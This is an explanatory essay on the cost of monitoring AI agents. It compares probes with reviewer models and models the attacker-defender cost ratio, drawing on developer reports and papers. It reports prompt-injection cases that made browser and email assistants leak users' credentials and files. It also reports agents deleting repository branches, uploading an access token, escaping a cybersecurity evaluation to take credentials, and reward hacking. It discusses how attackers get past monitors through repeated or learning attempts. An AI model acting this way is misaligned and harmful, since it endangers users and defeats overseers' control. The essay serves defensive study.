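# The cost of monitoring every AI action

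## What is monitored, and what a check costs

AI monitoring means checking what an AI system does while it is in use, so that someone can stop or repair a harmful step. It matters most for agents, language models that work through a task on their own by running programs, editing files and calling outside services. Harmful steps are rare and look much like harmless ones, so catching them requires checking a great many harmless steps too, and each check adds to the cost.

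A coding agent repairing a failing test might read forty files, edit three of them, run the tests, install a missing package, run the tests again, and push the result to a shared repository after two or three hundred such steps. Nearly all of these steps are routine, but one command among them could send a password file to an outside server. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at work inside the company. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox (a closed-off area where a program can do only limited damage) and ran without review. A separate AI agent reviewed the other 720 before they ran, approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to carry on, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. These figures don't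 measure harm, since a denial can be mistaken and a sandboxed action can still do damage.

### Actions, monitors and error rates

An action is one step that a monitor could judge, such as a reply, a command or a tool call (a request to run a program or service). A monitor is any automated check that scores an action, or a record of actions, for signs of harm. Monitors vary widely in size. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations a model has already computed. A reviewer model is a whole language model that reads the agent's actions, and often its reasoning, and judges them.

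Recall is the share of attacks a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. The AI developer Anthropic reports figures for both in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the check in its coding agent, Claude Code. The check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, so its recall was 83%. The miss rate is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30% (own arithmetic).

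The base rate is the share of all actions that are attacks. Defenders seldom know it, but it determines how likely a flag is to be correct. If one action in 10,000 is an attack, a million actions contain 100 attacks, and a monitor with Anthropic's error rates flags 83 of them along with about 4,000 harmless actions. Roughly one flag in fifty is correct (own arithmetic). This is presumably why OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, treats a flag as a reason to review the agent's actions, not as proof that anything went wrong.

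Monitoring overhead is the computation used to check an action divided by the computation used to produce it. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) measured two extremes on four open-weight agents, whose models anyone can download and inspect. A probe used about a hundred-millionth of the computation of the agent's own turn. A reviewer model, which processed about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) per action, used 4 to 64 times as much computation as the agent's turn. Most of that range comes from differences between the agents, because the reviewer used 1.1 to 1.3 × 10^14 operations per action while the agents' turns used 1.7 × 10^12 to 3.2 × 10^13. These agents are small, with 20 to 30 billion parameters, so the same reviewer should have a much lower overhead when it monitors a frontier model.

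Blocking monitoring has to finish before an action takes effect, as Claude Code's check does. After-the-fact monitoring reviews the record afterwards. OpenAI runs its reviewer model on internal Codex traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free up space, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. After-the-fact monitoring is less disruptive, but it suits only damage that someone can undo. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that once deployment has made a step permanent, a later check can only record what happened.

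### Three kinds of attacker

An outsider who misuses a model needs an account, and has to buy tokens and spend time on the wording for every attempt. The monitor also has to check honest customers' requests, and these account for most of the defender's cost in this case.

In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The attacker's main expense is writing that text once, and the agent's owner pays for the computing that carries out the attack. If a thousand agents read the same page, the attacker gets a thousand attempts for about the price of one. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe two cases in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*. Text hidden in a web page directed Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, to a user's banking site to extract login details, and a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let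 an attacker use an email to make the assistant send out a user's sensitive files.

Monitors also look for agents acting against their instructions, often without hostile intent. Anthropic lists one agent that deleted branches of a remote code repository because it misread an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In a far more serious case in July 2026, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation, ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and obtained credentials there. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI had no monitors for misaligned behaviour active on those evaluations.

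In that case the attacker had no budget of its own, because the model ran on compute that OpenAI supplied. A defender in this position decides how many actions the agent can take and can reserve part of the same budget for checking them. No defender can control an outsider's spending that way, so the ratio of monitoring cost to attack cost means something different here. The word "attack" covers all these cases, including the misread instruction, because the monitor has to catch the action whatever caused it.

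### The four parts of the bill

Compute is the obvious cost of monitoring. Monitors such as Anthropic's early real-time classifiers for model outputs fall between the probe and the reviewer model in cost. Srikumar and Nguyen report that these classifiers could add more than 20% to the cost of running the model. Record-keeping also adds to the compute bill. They argue that a bank that logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call would find the storage and processing impractical, though they give no figure.

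Blocking monitoring in particular adds delay. The reviewer model that Fayyazi and colleagues tested took 33 seconds per call, against 32 to 97 milliseconds for their probe-based gate. Over a task of 200 actions, that is nearly two hours of waiting with the reviewer and at most 20 seconds with the gate (own arithmetic). Almost all of the delay comes from the check itself, because the software that connects a monitor to an agent adds very little. In timing tests for *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), attaching a first monitor that returned immediately added about 0.4 milliseconds. Anthropic avoids some of the delay by not checking edits inside the project folder, reasoning that the user can review them later through version control.

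The cost of human review is harder to estimate, because reviewers do worse work as they review more. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource that every request uses up, though its results come from modelling, not from observing people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. It also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a research vendor replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so the gap may well be smaller in real work. Even so, 13.6% is too low for human approval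 to count as a reliable check.

The developers interviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched an agent live and mostly reviewed its output afterwards. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, calls command-by-command review the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Even when a monitor flags few actions, people still have to review a sample of those it passed, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends, to estimate how much it misses.

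The last part is harmless work that the monitor blocks or slows. When Fayyazi and colleagues put their gate on every action, one agent's completion rate on authorized tasks fell from 100% to 94%, and another's from 96.5% to 91.5%. The loss almost disappeared when they had the system ask an approver about repeated flags instead of steering the agent away each time. But the approver was simulated, and in a real deployment this fix would reduce blocked work by adding review. Claude Code's designers instead had the agent handle most false alarms itself. It gets the denial with a reason and usually finds another path, so a false alarm adds one retry. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and calls a person.

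### A worked example

In this example, where all the inputs are invented, a firm's agents take a million actions at $0.02 each, or $20,000 in all, and 100 of those actions are attacks. A blocking monitor with 80% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate checks every action, so it flags 80 attacks and about 5,000 harmless actions.

| Part of the bill | Invented input | Cost per million actions |
|---|---|---|
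| Compute | Monitoring overhead of 10%, or $0.002 per check | $2,000 |
| Delay | One second per check, with an hour of waiting priced at $5 | $1,400 |
| Human review | Three minutes per flag, at $60 an hour | $15,200 |
| Harmless work blocked | $1 in retries and lost work per false alarm | $5,000 |
| Total | | $23,600 |

On these numbers, checking costs more than the work, and compute makes up less than a tenth of the checking cost. The firm pays about $295 for each attack it catches. Free compute would save the firm $2,000, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would bring the total down to about $5,600.

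The costs change greatly if the firm uses a slow, compute-heavy reviewer on every action. Fayyazi and colleagues measured a delay of 33 seconds for their reviewer and an overhead of 4 at the lowest. With those values, compute rises to $80,000 and delay to about $46,000, and the total is about $146,000. The largest cost therefore depends on the monitor, and an argument that considers only one cost can be right about it and still get the total badly wrong. The table leaves out the harm from the 20 attacks that the monitor misses.

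### Why the question became practical

When language models mostly wrote text for a person to read, a bad output usually did damage only if that person acted on it. In 2025 and 2026, agents began to act more often and with wider permissions. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a rise in the share of "action" tools, which let an agent edit files, run code or move money, from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The figures match those in Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which classified 177,436 publicly available tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. These are shares of downloads, which record installations rather than calls, so they show what developers were equipping agents to do and only indirectly what the agents did. (The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting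 share as 24% in a figure caption.) According to the summary, the number of public tools rose from about 5,000 to 177,000, and downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was monitoring its frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools.

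People who accept that checking costs money hold four different views about what a defender should do. One is that checking everything favours the attacker, who pays only for attempts while the defender pays to check all the traffic. Others think full coverage is affordable, because a cheap monitor can look at every action and escalate only the suspicious ones to a more expensive monitor. A more frugal view, close to the advice of Srikumar and Nguyen, is that checking a sample is enough for most work, with heavier monitoring where the stakes are high. The most demanding view is that high-risk work needs a strong reviewer on every action. OpenAI comes close to this with the system it announced in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which sends internal Codex traffic and frontier training runs straight to a reviewer model without screening them with cheap probes first.

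## The case that universal screening favours the attacker

The most pessimistic view of monitoring is that a defender far richer than the attacker can still run out of money first if there is enough harmless traffic to check.

### The cost ratio

Suppose that a system takes N actions and that A of them are attacks. If a check costs m and an attempt costs a, the defender pays N × m and the attacker pays A × a. The base rate b is A/N, so the defender's bill divided by the attacker's is

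m / (b × a)

The ratio gets worse for the defender as attacks get rarer, because b is in the denominator. In the worked example above, each check cost $0.002 in compute and one action in 10,000 was an attack. If each attempt costs the attacker $1, the defender spends 20 times as much as the attacker. If only one action in a million is an attack, the defender spends 2,000 times as much (own arithmetic).

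A rich defender can live with a bad ratio up to a point. With a compute advantage of K, and treating compute and money as interchangeable, the defender has a budget of K × A × a to spread over N actions. The most it can afford per check is therefore

m = K × b × a

If K is 1,000, an attempt costs $1 and one action in a million is an attack, the defender has $1,000 per attack to spend on checking a million actions. The limit is therefore $0.001 per action, and the $0.002 check costs twice that.

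Now suppose harmless traffic doubles but there is still only one attack. The defender's $1,000 has to cover two million actions, so the most it can spend on each check falls to a twentieth of a cent, without the attacker doing anything. On this view, a product becomes harder to protect as it succeeds, because every new honest user reduces the money available for each check.

### Repeated attempts

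An attacker often needs to get past the monitor only once, so the monitor has to catch every attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Chance that one try succeeds | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 84% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
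| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The top row uses the miss rate that Anthropic reported for the check in Claude Code. An attacker who got through at that rate and paid $1 per attempt would probably succeed for less than $10. A success costs the attacker a/q on average, so a monitor that lets through a tenth as many attacks makes each success ten times as expensive. But the defender has to run the better monitor on all N actions.

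The formula exaggerates the danger when the attempts are similar. A monitor that blocks a malicious command will usually block the same command the next time, so a thousand copies are only slightly more likely to succeed than one. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes this point about worms and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026). They can attack on an enormous scale, but they repeat one technique, so their attempts against a given target typically all fail or all succeed. Lohn worries that AI agents could make every attempt different, which would make the formula much more accurate for real attacks.

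An attacker who learns from failure does better than the formula predicts. In Lohn's extreme case, each defence stops the first probe but the attacker then knows how to beat it, so getting past n defences takes only 2n attempts. How quickly an attacker learns depends partly on what the monitor reveals. Claude Code's check returns a reason with each denial, which helps an honest agent find another route but could also help a hijacked one.

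Lohn nevertheless reaches a fairly hopeful conclusion for defenders. If each of n defences fails with probability p, and they fail independently, a single attack gets past all of them with probability p^n. The chance that at least one of N attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − p^n)^N. Ten poor defences that each fail 43% of the time keep that chance at about one in a thousand against five attacks. Keeping it there against five million attacks would take only 17 more defences of the same quality (own arithmetic). The defender could therefore offset a millionfold increase in the attacker's costs with a less than threefold increase in its own.

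That result depends on the defences failing independently. A password and a firewall probably do, at least roughly, but several language models reading the same record of an agent's actions may well miss the same things, in which case ten monitors would catch little more than one. Lohn also notes that adding more defences can slow work and annoy users.

### Bugs and spam

The argument is much older than AI agents. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) argued that attackers can strike wherever they like, while defenders "have to defend everywhere". He imagined a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who wants to break into an army's computer, can do 1,000 hours of testing a year, and Brian, who defends it, can do 10 million. After a year Paddy has found about one bug. Anderson says Brian has found 100,000,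 with a 10% chance that Paddy's is among them, but his inputs actually give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance (own arithmetic). Brian has 10,000 times Paddy's resources and will still almost certainly miss the bug Paddy found.

Brian's hopeless odds don't apply directly to a monitor. He has to find Paddy's bug before Paddy uses it, whereas a monitor only has to detect a harmful action when it happens, whichever bug made it possible.

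Anderson's suggested ways around the attacker's advantage carry over better to AI monitoring. He proposed fixing many bugs at once, for example with a new compiler that removes a whole class of them. He also proposed making the security-critical part of a system small enough to check thoroughly, though he doubted that software companies would accept the inconvenience. A sandbox similarly reduces how many of an agent's actions need checking. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, only 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. If the sandbox contains the harm from the rest, the same budget can fund checks that are 14 times as expensive (own arithmetic).

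Spam is a real, large-scale attack that researchers have measured. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) had to count the sales that spam produced without sending any spam themselves. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet whose machines fetched their instructions through relays. They ran eight of these relays and altered the instructions passing through, so that some of Storm's spam linked to harmless copies of the advertised websites. Their copy of an online pharmacy returned an error at the checkout, and they counted each attempt to pay as a sale.

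Over 26 days, the pharmacy campaign sent 347,590,389 messages. Mail servers accepted roughly 83 million of them, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to make purchases totalling $2,731.88, or one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages (own arithmetic). An attack can evidently continue at a success rate that would count as failure in almost any other business.

Each attempt costs a spammer very little. Kanich and colleagues cite a retail price of under $80 per million messages, which is less than a hundredth of a cent each. They also describe anti-spam as a multi-billion-dollar industry. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, cites an estimate that all the world's spammers together earned tens of millions of dollars a year. Defenders were therefore spending at least twenty times what the attackers took in (own arithmetic), which is strong evidence that defending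 costs far more than attacking.

The same study also contains evidence against the pessimistic view. At the retail price, sending the pharmacy messages would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times what they brought in. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators ran the campaign themselves and so avoided the retail price. They conclude that margins may have been thin enough for new defences to hurt spammers, though they warn against generalising from one campaign. Of the pharmacy advertisements that the researchers routed to their own test accounts, Gmail let about 7 in 100,000 into the inbox, and Hotmail let in none. Free e-mail services filtered every message and stayed in business, so a defender can bear a very unfavourable cost ratio when m is small enough.

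### Attackers have budgets too

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, ask why most internet users escape harm despite weak security habits. In a survey they cite, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, yet fewer than 5% of people are estimated to have an account hijacked in a given year. If attackers exploited every weakness they could reach, most people would be victims.

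Their explanation is that an attacker who targets a crowd has to make a profit on average. The expected gain is the sum, over everyone attacked, of the chance that the person falls for it times what the attacker would get. The attacker then has to allow for fraud that a bank or other provider catches, and subtract the cost of reaching all those people. Knowing the name of someone's dog might open the occasional bank account, but learning a million dogs' names costs far more than the accounts are worth. Hardly anyone does it, so people with terrible passwords go unharmed.

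Herley adds that attackers have a base-rate problem too. When good targets are rare, most of the people an attacker picks will be worthless targets, just as most of a monitor's alarms are false when attacks are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in twenty to pay off. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else, and few classifiers are that good.

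Some evidence suggests that attackers try to limit their effort. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams predicted that mass attackers would be slow to adopt new vulnerabilities because developing an exploit takes a lot of work up front. They also predicted that these attackers would prefer easy vulnerabilities and use only one per version of a program. Their data on about two million attack signatures supported these predictions.

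I'd expect this

 brake to weaken if AI makes effort cheap. A person can't research a million strangers and their dogs, but a language model might do it for a few cents each. Herley distinguishes scalable attacks, where doubling the number of targets adds very little cost, from attacks that need separate work on every target. Text planted on a popular web page is already scalable. Tailoring an attack to one company's agents used to take skilled labour, and that is the kind of labour language models are good at replacing.

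Some attackers also don't need to make a profit. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers who want revenge or fame, and those who single out one victim. Someone who wants help with a weapon, or a government after a rival's secrets, can keep trying even if every attempt loses money. The reply therefore holds better for ordinary fraud than for the attacks that AI developers fear most.

Targeted attackers, however, have to choose their victims. According to Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, attacking users individually is profitable only if a few users hold most of the value and the attacker can tell who they are. A defender can usually identify the valuable targets too, and can put more intensive checks around those few systems.

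A defender also doesn't always have to guess where the next attack will come. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues modelled a defender who responds to past attacks, against an attacker who knows the defender's strategy. They found that reacting can work as well as the best strategy planned in advance, under conditions that include no single attack being catastrophic. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that deletes a branch someone can restore, but risky for one that can transfer money or publish a customer database.

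### Raising the price of an attempt

A provider can make attempts more expensive by banning accounts, checking identities and limiting how fast anyone can try. Suppose an attempt costs five cents in tokens, a new account costs $20, and 80% of attempts get the account banned. Each attempt then costs about $16 on average, including replacement accounts. With $300 to spend and a 1% chance of success per attempt, the attacker gets about 18 attempts and a 17% chance of at least one success. Without bans, the same money would buy 6,000 attempts and make at least one success almost certain (own arithmetic, with invented inputs).

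Raising a doesn't necessarily let the defender spend more on each check. If the attacker's budget is fixed, the number of attempts falls in proportion, so b × a and the limit on m stay the same. The defender benefits because the attacker can make fewer attempts.

Detection also interrupts attackers' learning. In Lohn's example, there are 15 defences, each takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and every attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. Even with 100,000 attackers who all learn from their failures, the chance of even one breach is below 5%. Doubling the detection rate cuts that chance to about one in a hundred million. The model favours the defender by assuming that attackers don't share what they learn and that each detection lets the defender repair every broken defence.

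Blacklisting had little effect on the Storm spam botnet because its operators could replace blocked machines at almost no cost. Of the Storm machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist. Most of those were on it before they received their orders, and half of the others were added within an hour and a half. But Kanich and colleagues estimate that Storm could recruit between 3,500 and 8,500 new machines a day. Banning an AI account will have just as little effect if the attacker can replace it for pennies. Identity checks help by making replacement expensive, though they also burden honest customers, and a false alarm can lock one of them out.

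None of this affects someone who plants instructions on a web page, because that attacker has no account to lose. If the page costs $10 to write and a thousand agents read it, each attempt costs a cent. With the earlier values of K and b, the limit on m falls to a thousandth of a cent (own arithmetic). But all thousand attempts use the same text, so once a monitor has caught it in one place, the defender can block it everywhere else.

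### Budgets that grow with traffic

The limit on what the defender can spend per check, m = K × b × a, is the defender's total budget divided by N, so it doesn't depend on the attacker, though the formula makes it look as if it does. The limit shrinks as traffic grows only if the budget stays the same. That is an odd assumption for a commercial service, because customers pay mostly for harmless traffic.

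Suppose instead that the defender sets aside a fixed share s of what it spends on running the model. If each of N actions costs c to produce, the monitoring budget is s × c × N, so the defender can spend s × c on each check, regardless of the number of actions. At two cents an action and a share of 10%, that is $0.002 per check. With one $1 attack in a million actions, the total budget is $2,000, which gives the defender a compute advantage of 2,000. If harmless traffic doubles, the base rate of attacks halves and the compute advantage doubles to 4,000, but the limit per check is still $0.002 (own arithmetic).

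This seems to me

 the best answer to the claim that growth favours the attacker. It has limits, because free users add traffic without adding revenue, and a company in a price war may resent even a 10% surcharge. Falling prices matter less than they might appear to. If the cost of producing an action drops by 90%, the monitoring budget drops with it, but a monitor that runs on the same kind of hardware should get cheaper too. Human reviewers won't. Some defensive spending, such as training a monitor, happens once and doesn't grow with traffic at all.

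The cost ratio also leaves out the damage that an attack would do. At one attack in a million actions, a $0.002 check costs the defender $2,000 for every $1 the attacker spends. If the monitor catches 80% of attacks, checking every action still pays for itself if the average attack would do more than $2,500 of damage (own arithmetic, counting compute alone). A stolen customer database could easily cost more than that.

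### When the agent is the attacker

The ratio makes least sense when the defender fears the agent itself. The developer pays for the agent's harmful actions as well as its harmless ones, so *a* is a cost to the defender. The ratio then compares two parts of the developer's own bill and can't be used to predict who will run out of money.

Repeated attempts still matter, because an agent that takes a million actions has up to a million chances to do harm. But these chances are far from independent, because copies of one model tend to behave alike. A monitor that misses a harmful pattern in one copy will probably miss it in the others. However, a single confirmed catch is a reason to stop every copy at once, which no defender can do to a crowd of human attackers.

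Monitoring overhead is the useful measure here, and it doesn't depend on the base rate. If the overhead is 10%, the developer pays 10% more for the agent's work, whether one action in a thousand is harmful or one in a billion.

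## The case that full coverage is affordable: cheap probes

Many services could tolerate a monitoring overhead of 10%. A probe can reduce that overhead to about a millionth of one percent, because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. With overhead that low, a defender hardly needs to care how much harmless traffic there is.

### How a probe works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises the list layer by layer before it chooses the next token. In the agents that Fayyazi and colleagues studied, each list had between about 2,800 and 6,700 numbers (own arithmetic, from their operation counts). A probe takes the list from one layer, often near the middle of the model, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, which is a dot product. For token j, with activations x_j, the score is

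s_j = w · x_j + b

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant called the bias. The probe raises a flag if the score is above a threshold. With lists of only three numbers, weights of (2, −1, 0.5), activations of (1, 0, 2) and a bias of −2 give a score of 2 + 0 + 1 − 2 = 1, which a threshold of 0 would turn into a flag.

To find good weights, a developer runs labelled examples of harmful and harmless text through the model and stores the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used a common method that turns each score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−s). It then adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of −log p over the harmful examples and −log(1 − p) over the harmless ones. Fayyazi and colleagues calculated the weights directly:

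w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ is the average of the activations just before forbidden actions, and μ₀ is the average before permitted ones. Their difference points from "permitted" towards "forbidden". Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, gives less weight to numbers in the activations that vary a lot anyway. Neither method changes the language model, and a fit like this takes minutes.

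If every harmful training example involved shutting down a server and no harmless one did, the probe might learn only to spot shutdowns. Fayyazi and colleagues therefore included harmless examples in which the agent had permission to take the same critical actions. They set the threshold so that 10% of these authorized actions scored above it.

### One score for a long text

A probe scores each token, then has to combine the scores. Averaging works for short texts but dilutes a brief harmful passage in a long one. Ten harmful tokens in an input of 900,000 make up one part in 90,000 of the average. Taking the highest score avoids this but causes false alarms. If one harmless token in a million scores high by chance, an input of 900,000 tokens has about a 60% chance of containing at least one (own arithmetic, treating tokens as independent).

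An attention probe learns how much each token should count:

score = Σ exp(q · x_j)(v · x_j) / Σ exp(q · x_j)

The weights v measure how harmful a token looks, and the weights q measure how relevant it is. Another compromise is to average the scores over a short sliding window and take the highest average, so that a harmful sentence still stands out but one odd token doesn't.

### What probes cost on agents

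Fayyazi and colleagues built a test in which a single fact decides whether an agent may take an action. In one task, the user wants the monthly cloud bill below $5,000, and the easiest way to save is to stop a group of machines. In the forbidden version, the agent finds a note that another team has reserved the machines and that nobody may stop them. In the authorized version, only that fact changes. The test used 24 such task templates, on topics such as data exports, access rights and backups, and all the tools were mock-ups.

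The agents were Qwen3.8-27B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and gpt-oss-20b. The probe read each agent's activations after it had finished reasoning but before it wrote the tool call. On 43,210 new actions, of which 3,079 were violations, the probe's AUROC was 0.94. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. At its threshold, the probe flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the agent, and 7% to 14% of the authorized critical actions.

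They measured the probe's computation and running time on 3,424 of these decisions. The finished probe averages ten scores, from two versions at each of five layers. That takes 56,000 to 133,000 operations per action, or 9 to 19 microseconds on an ordinary processor.

| Agent | Type | Parameters active per token | Reviewer's cost ÷ agent's turn | Same, without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | Dense | 25.6 billion | 4.0 | 7 |
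| Muse | Dense | 26.5 billion | 7.7 | 16 |
| Gemma-4 | Mixture of experts | 3.8 billion | 41.2 | 83 |
| gpt-oss | Mixture of experts | 3.6 billion | 63.9 | 108 |

The reviewer in every case was Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model that uses nearly all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, called experts. Gemma-4 uses 8 of its 128. The reviewer therefore used about seven times as much compute per token as the two mixture-of-experts agents. It also processed many more tokens, including about 1,800 tokens of its own reasoning per call.

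Caching lets the reviewer reuse its work on the earlier part of an episode, so the lower figures are its best case. The delay of 33 seconds per call applies when the reviewer handles one call at a time on an H100, a data-centre chip. Handling 24 calls together used only 3.2 seconds of chip time per call, so after-the-fact monitoring takes much less chip time than the delay suggests. An agent still has to wait for a blocking check, and gpt-oss needed only 5.8 seconds for its own turn.

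In the worked example, where an action costs two cents, an overhead of 10^-8 adds a fiftieth of a cent per million actions. If one of those actions is an attack that costs $1 to attempt, the attacker spends 5,000 times as much as the defender (own arithmetic). This reverses the cost ratio that the pessimistic view depends on.

The figure of 10^-8 covers only the dot products. In the experiment, the gate ran the agent's model over the text once more to get the activations, so it took 32 to 97 milliseconds instead of a few microseconds. That is still under 2% of the turn time of each of the three agents for which one was reported. But if the extra pass raised the overhead to 1%, checking a million actions would cost $200, and the defender would again spend far more than the attacker (own arithmetic). To get the full saving, the software that runs the agent has to pass on the activations as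 it produces them.

The probe was only slightly less accurate than the reviewer on the actions that both scored, and a gate using either monitor at the same false-positive rate prevented about as many violations. Fayyazi and colleagues also restarted episodes from just before the agent had broken a rule, with the probe screening every action. The system shifted the agent's activations away from the violation on the first flag and asked the simulated approver on later flags. Violations fell from 70% of episodes to 9% for Gemma-4 and from 41% to 7% for Qwen3.8. They fell less for Muse, from 35% to 20%, and for gpt-oss, from 78% to 60%.

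The reviewer was an expensive baseline, though, and a probe probably saves much less compared with the cheapest text monitors. Fayyazi and colleagues also trained a much simpler classifier on word counts from everything the agent had seen and written. It takes very little compute, and its AUROC at the same moment was 0.93, almost the same as the probe's.

### Earlier results on conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues had already compared probes with cheaper language-model monitors in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). They wanted to detect conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, in which a mistake could do serious harm. Their probe used activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it only on conversations written by GPT-4o, then tested it on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental-health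 conversations and tool use.

The probe's mean AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as for language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and it used roughly a millionth of their compute. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, its recall was only 43%, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probe may have learned to detect what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand and found high agreement.

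Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash for a service with real users. They looked for requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell apart from honest security work. For example, someone asking how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 is probably a student. Because attacks are rare, the researchers scored each monitor by a weighted error that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

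The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected had a weighted error of 2.64%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a monitor, had 2.04%, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 2.21%, and the smaller Flash Lite had 3.71%. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. Kramár and colleagues claim in places that their probes beat the language models, but "comparable" is a fairer description given these figures and their wide error bars. Google has since put probes of this kind into user-facing versions of Gemini.

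How the probes combined token scores mattered a great deal on long inputs. The prompts were often close to a million tokens long, with attack requests hidden among code from public repositories. The probes had been trained only on short prompts, except in the fifth row.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
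| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, scored by its highest tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, best ten-token window (the selected probe) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long inputs fixed the attention probe but cost 22 times as much, because the stored activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. The sliding window did nearly as well without the extra cost. On long inputs, the plain attention probe missed seven attacks in eight but raised almost no false alarms, so an operator might have thought it was working well.

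The ranking also depended on other differences in traffic. The selected probe and Flash each missed 8.6% of short attacks. When attacks developed over several turns, the probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%. The probe did better on harmless security questions, flagging 7% against Flash's 14%. A single accuracy figure for a probe is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on a different mix of requests. The tests covered only what users typed, so they don't show how well the same designs would judge an agent's tool calls.

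### Monitoring without the activations

A company that rents a closed model usually receives only the model's text, so it can't use a probe, which reads the model's activations. The model's provider can run one, as Google does, but then the provider decides which harms to look for. These limits matter less when a developer monitors its own agents, because it already has the activations. But the developer still has to refit the probe for each new model, because a probe's weights don't work on a different model's activations.

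A company without access could instead run a second, very small model on the text and probe that model. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) did this in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* to detect reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's automatic check without doing what the task intended. They trained an encoder with 14 million parameters for 15 hours on a laptop. It turns the record of an agent's work into a list of 128 numbers, and training places records close together if they match on three facts: whether the agent passed the check, whether it cheated, and whether it had instructions to cheat. A simple probe then uses the 128 numbers to classify the record as reward hacking or not.

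On 442 records, at a 5% false-positive rate, the probe caught 91% of the cheating and a prompted GPT-5.4 caught 71%. The probe caught 83% in a harder test, where the negatives came from agents that had instructions to cheat but didn't. Belenky and colleagues estimate that the probe costs about a millionth of a dollar per record, compared with about a cent for GPT-5.4. They call this estimate rough and count only the laptop's electricity, so GPT-5.4 could cost anywhere from a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much as the probe. Even at ten times their estimate, a probe check would cost a hundredth of the $0.001 limit in the earlier example of a defender with 1,000 times the attacker's resources (own arithmetic).

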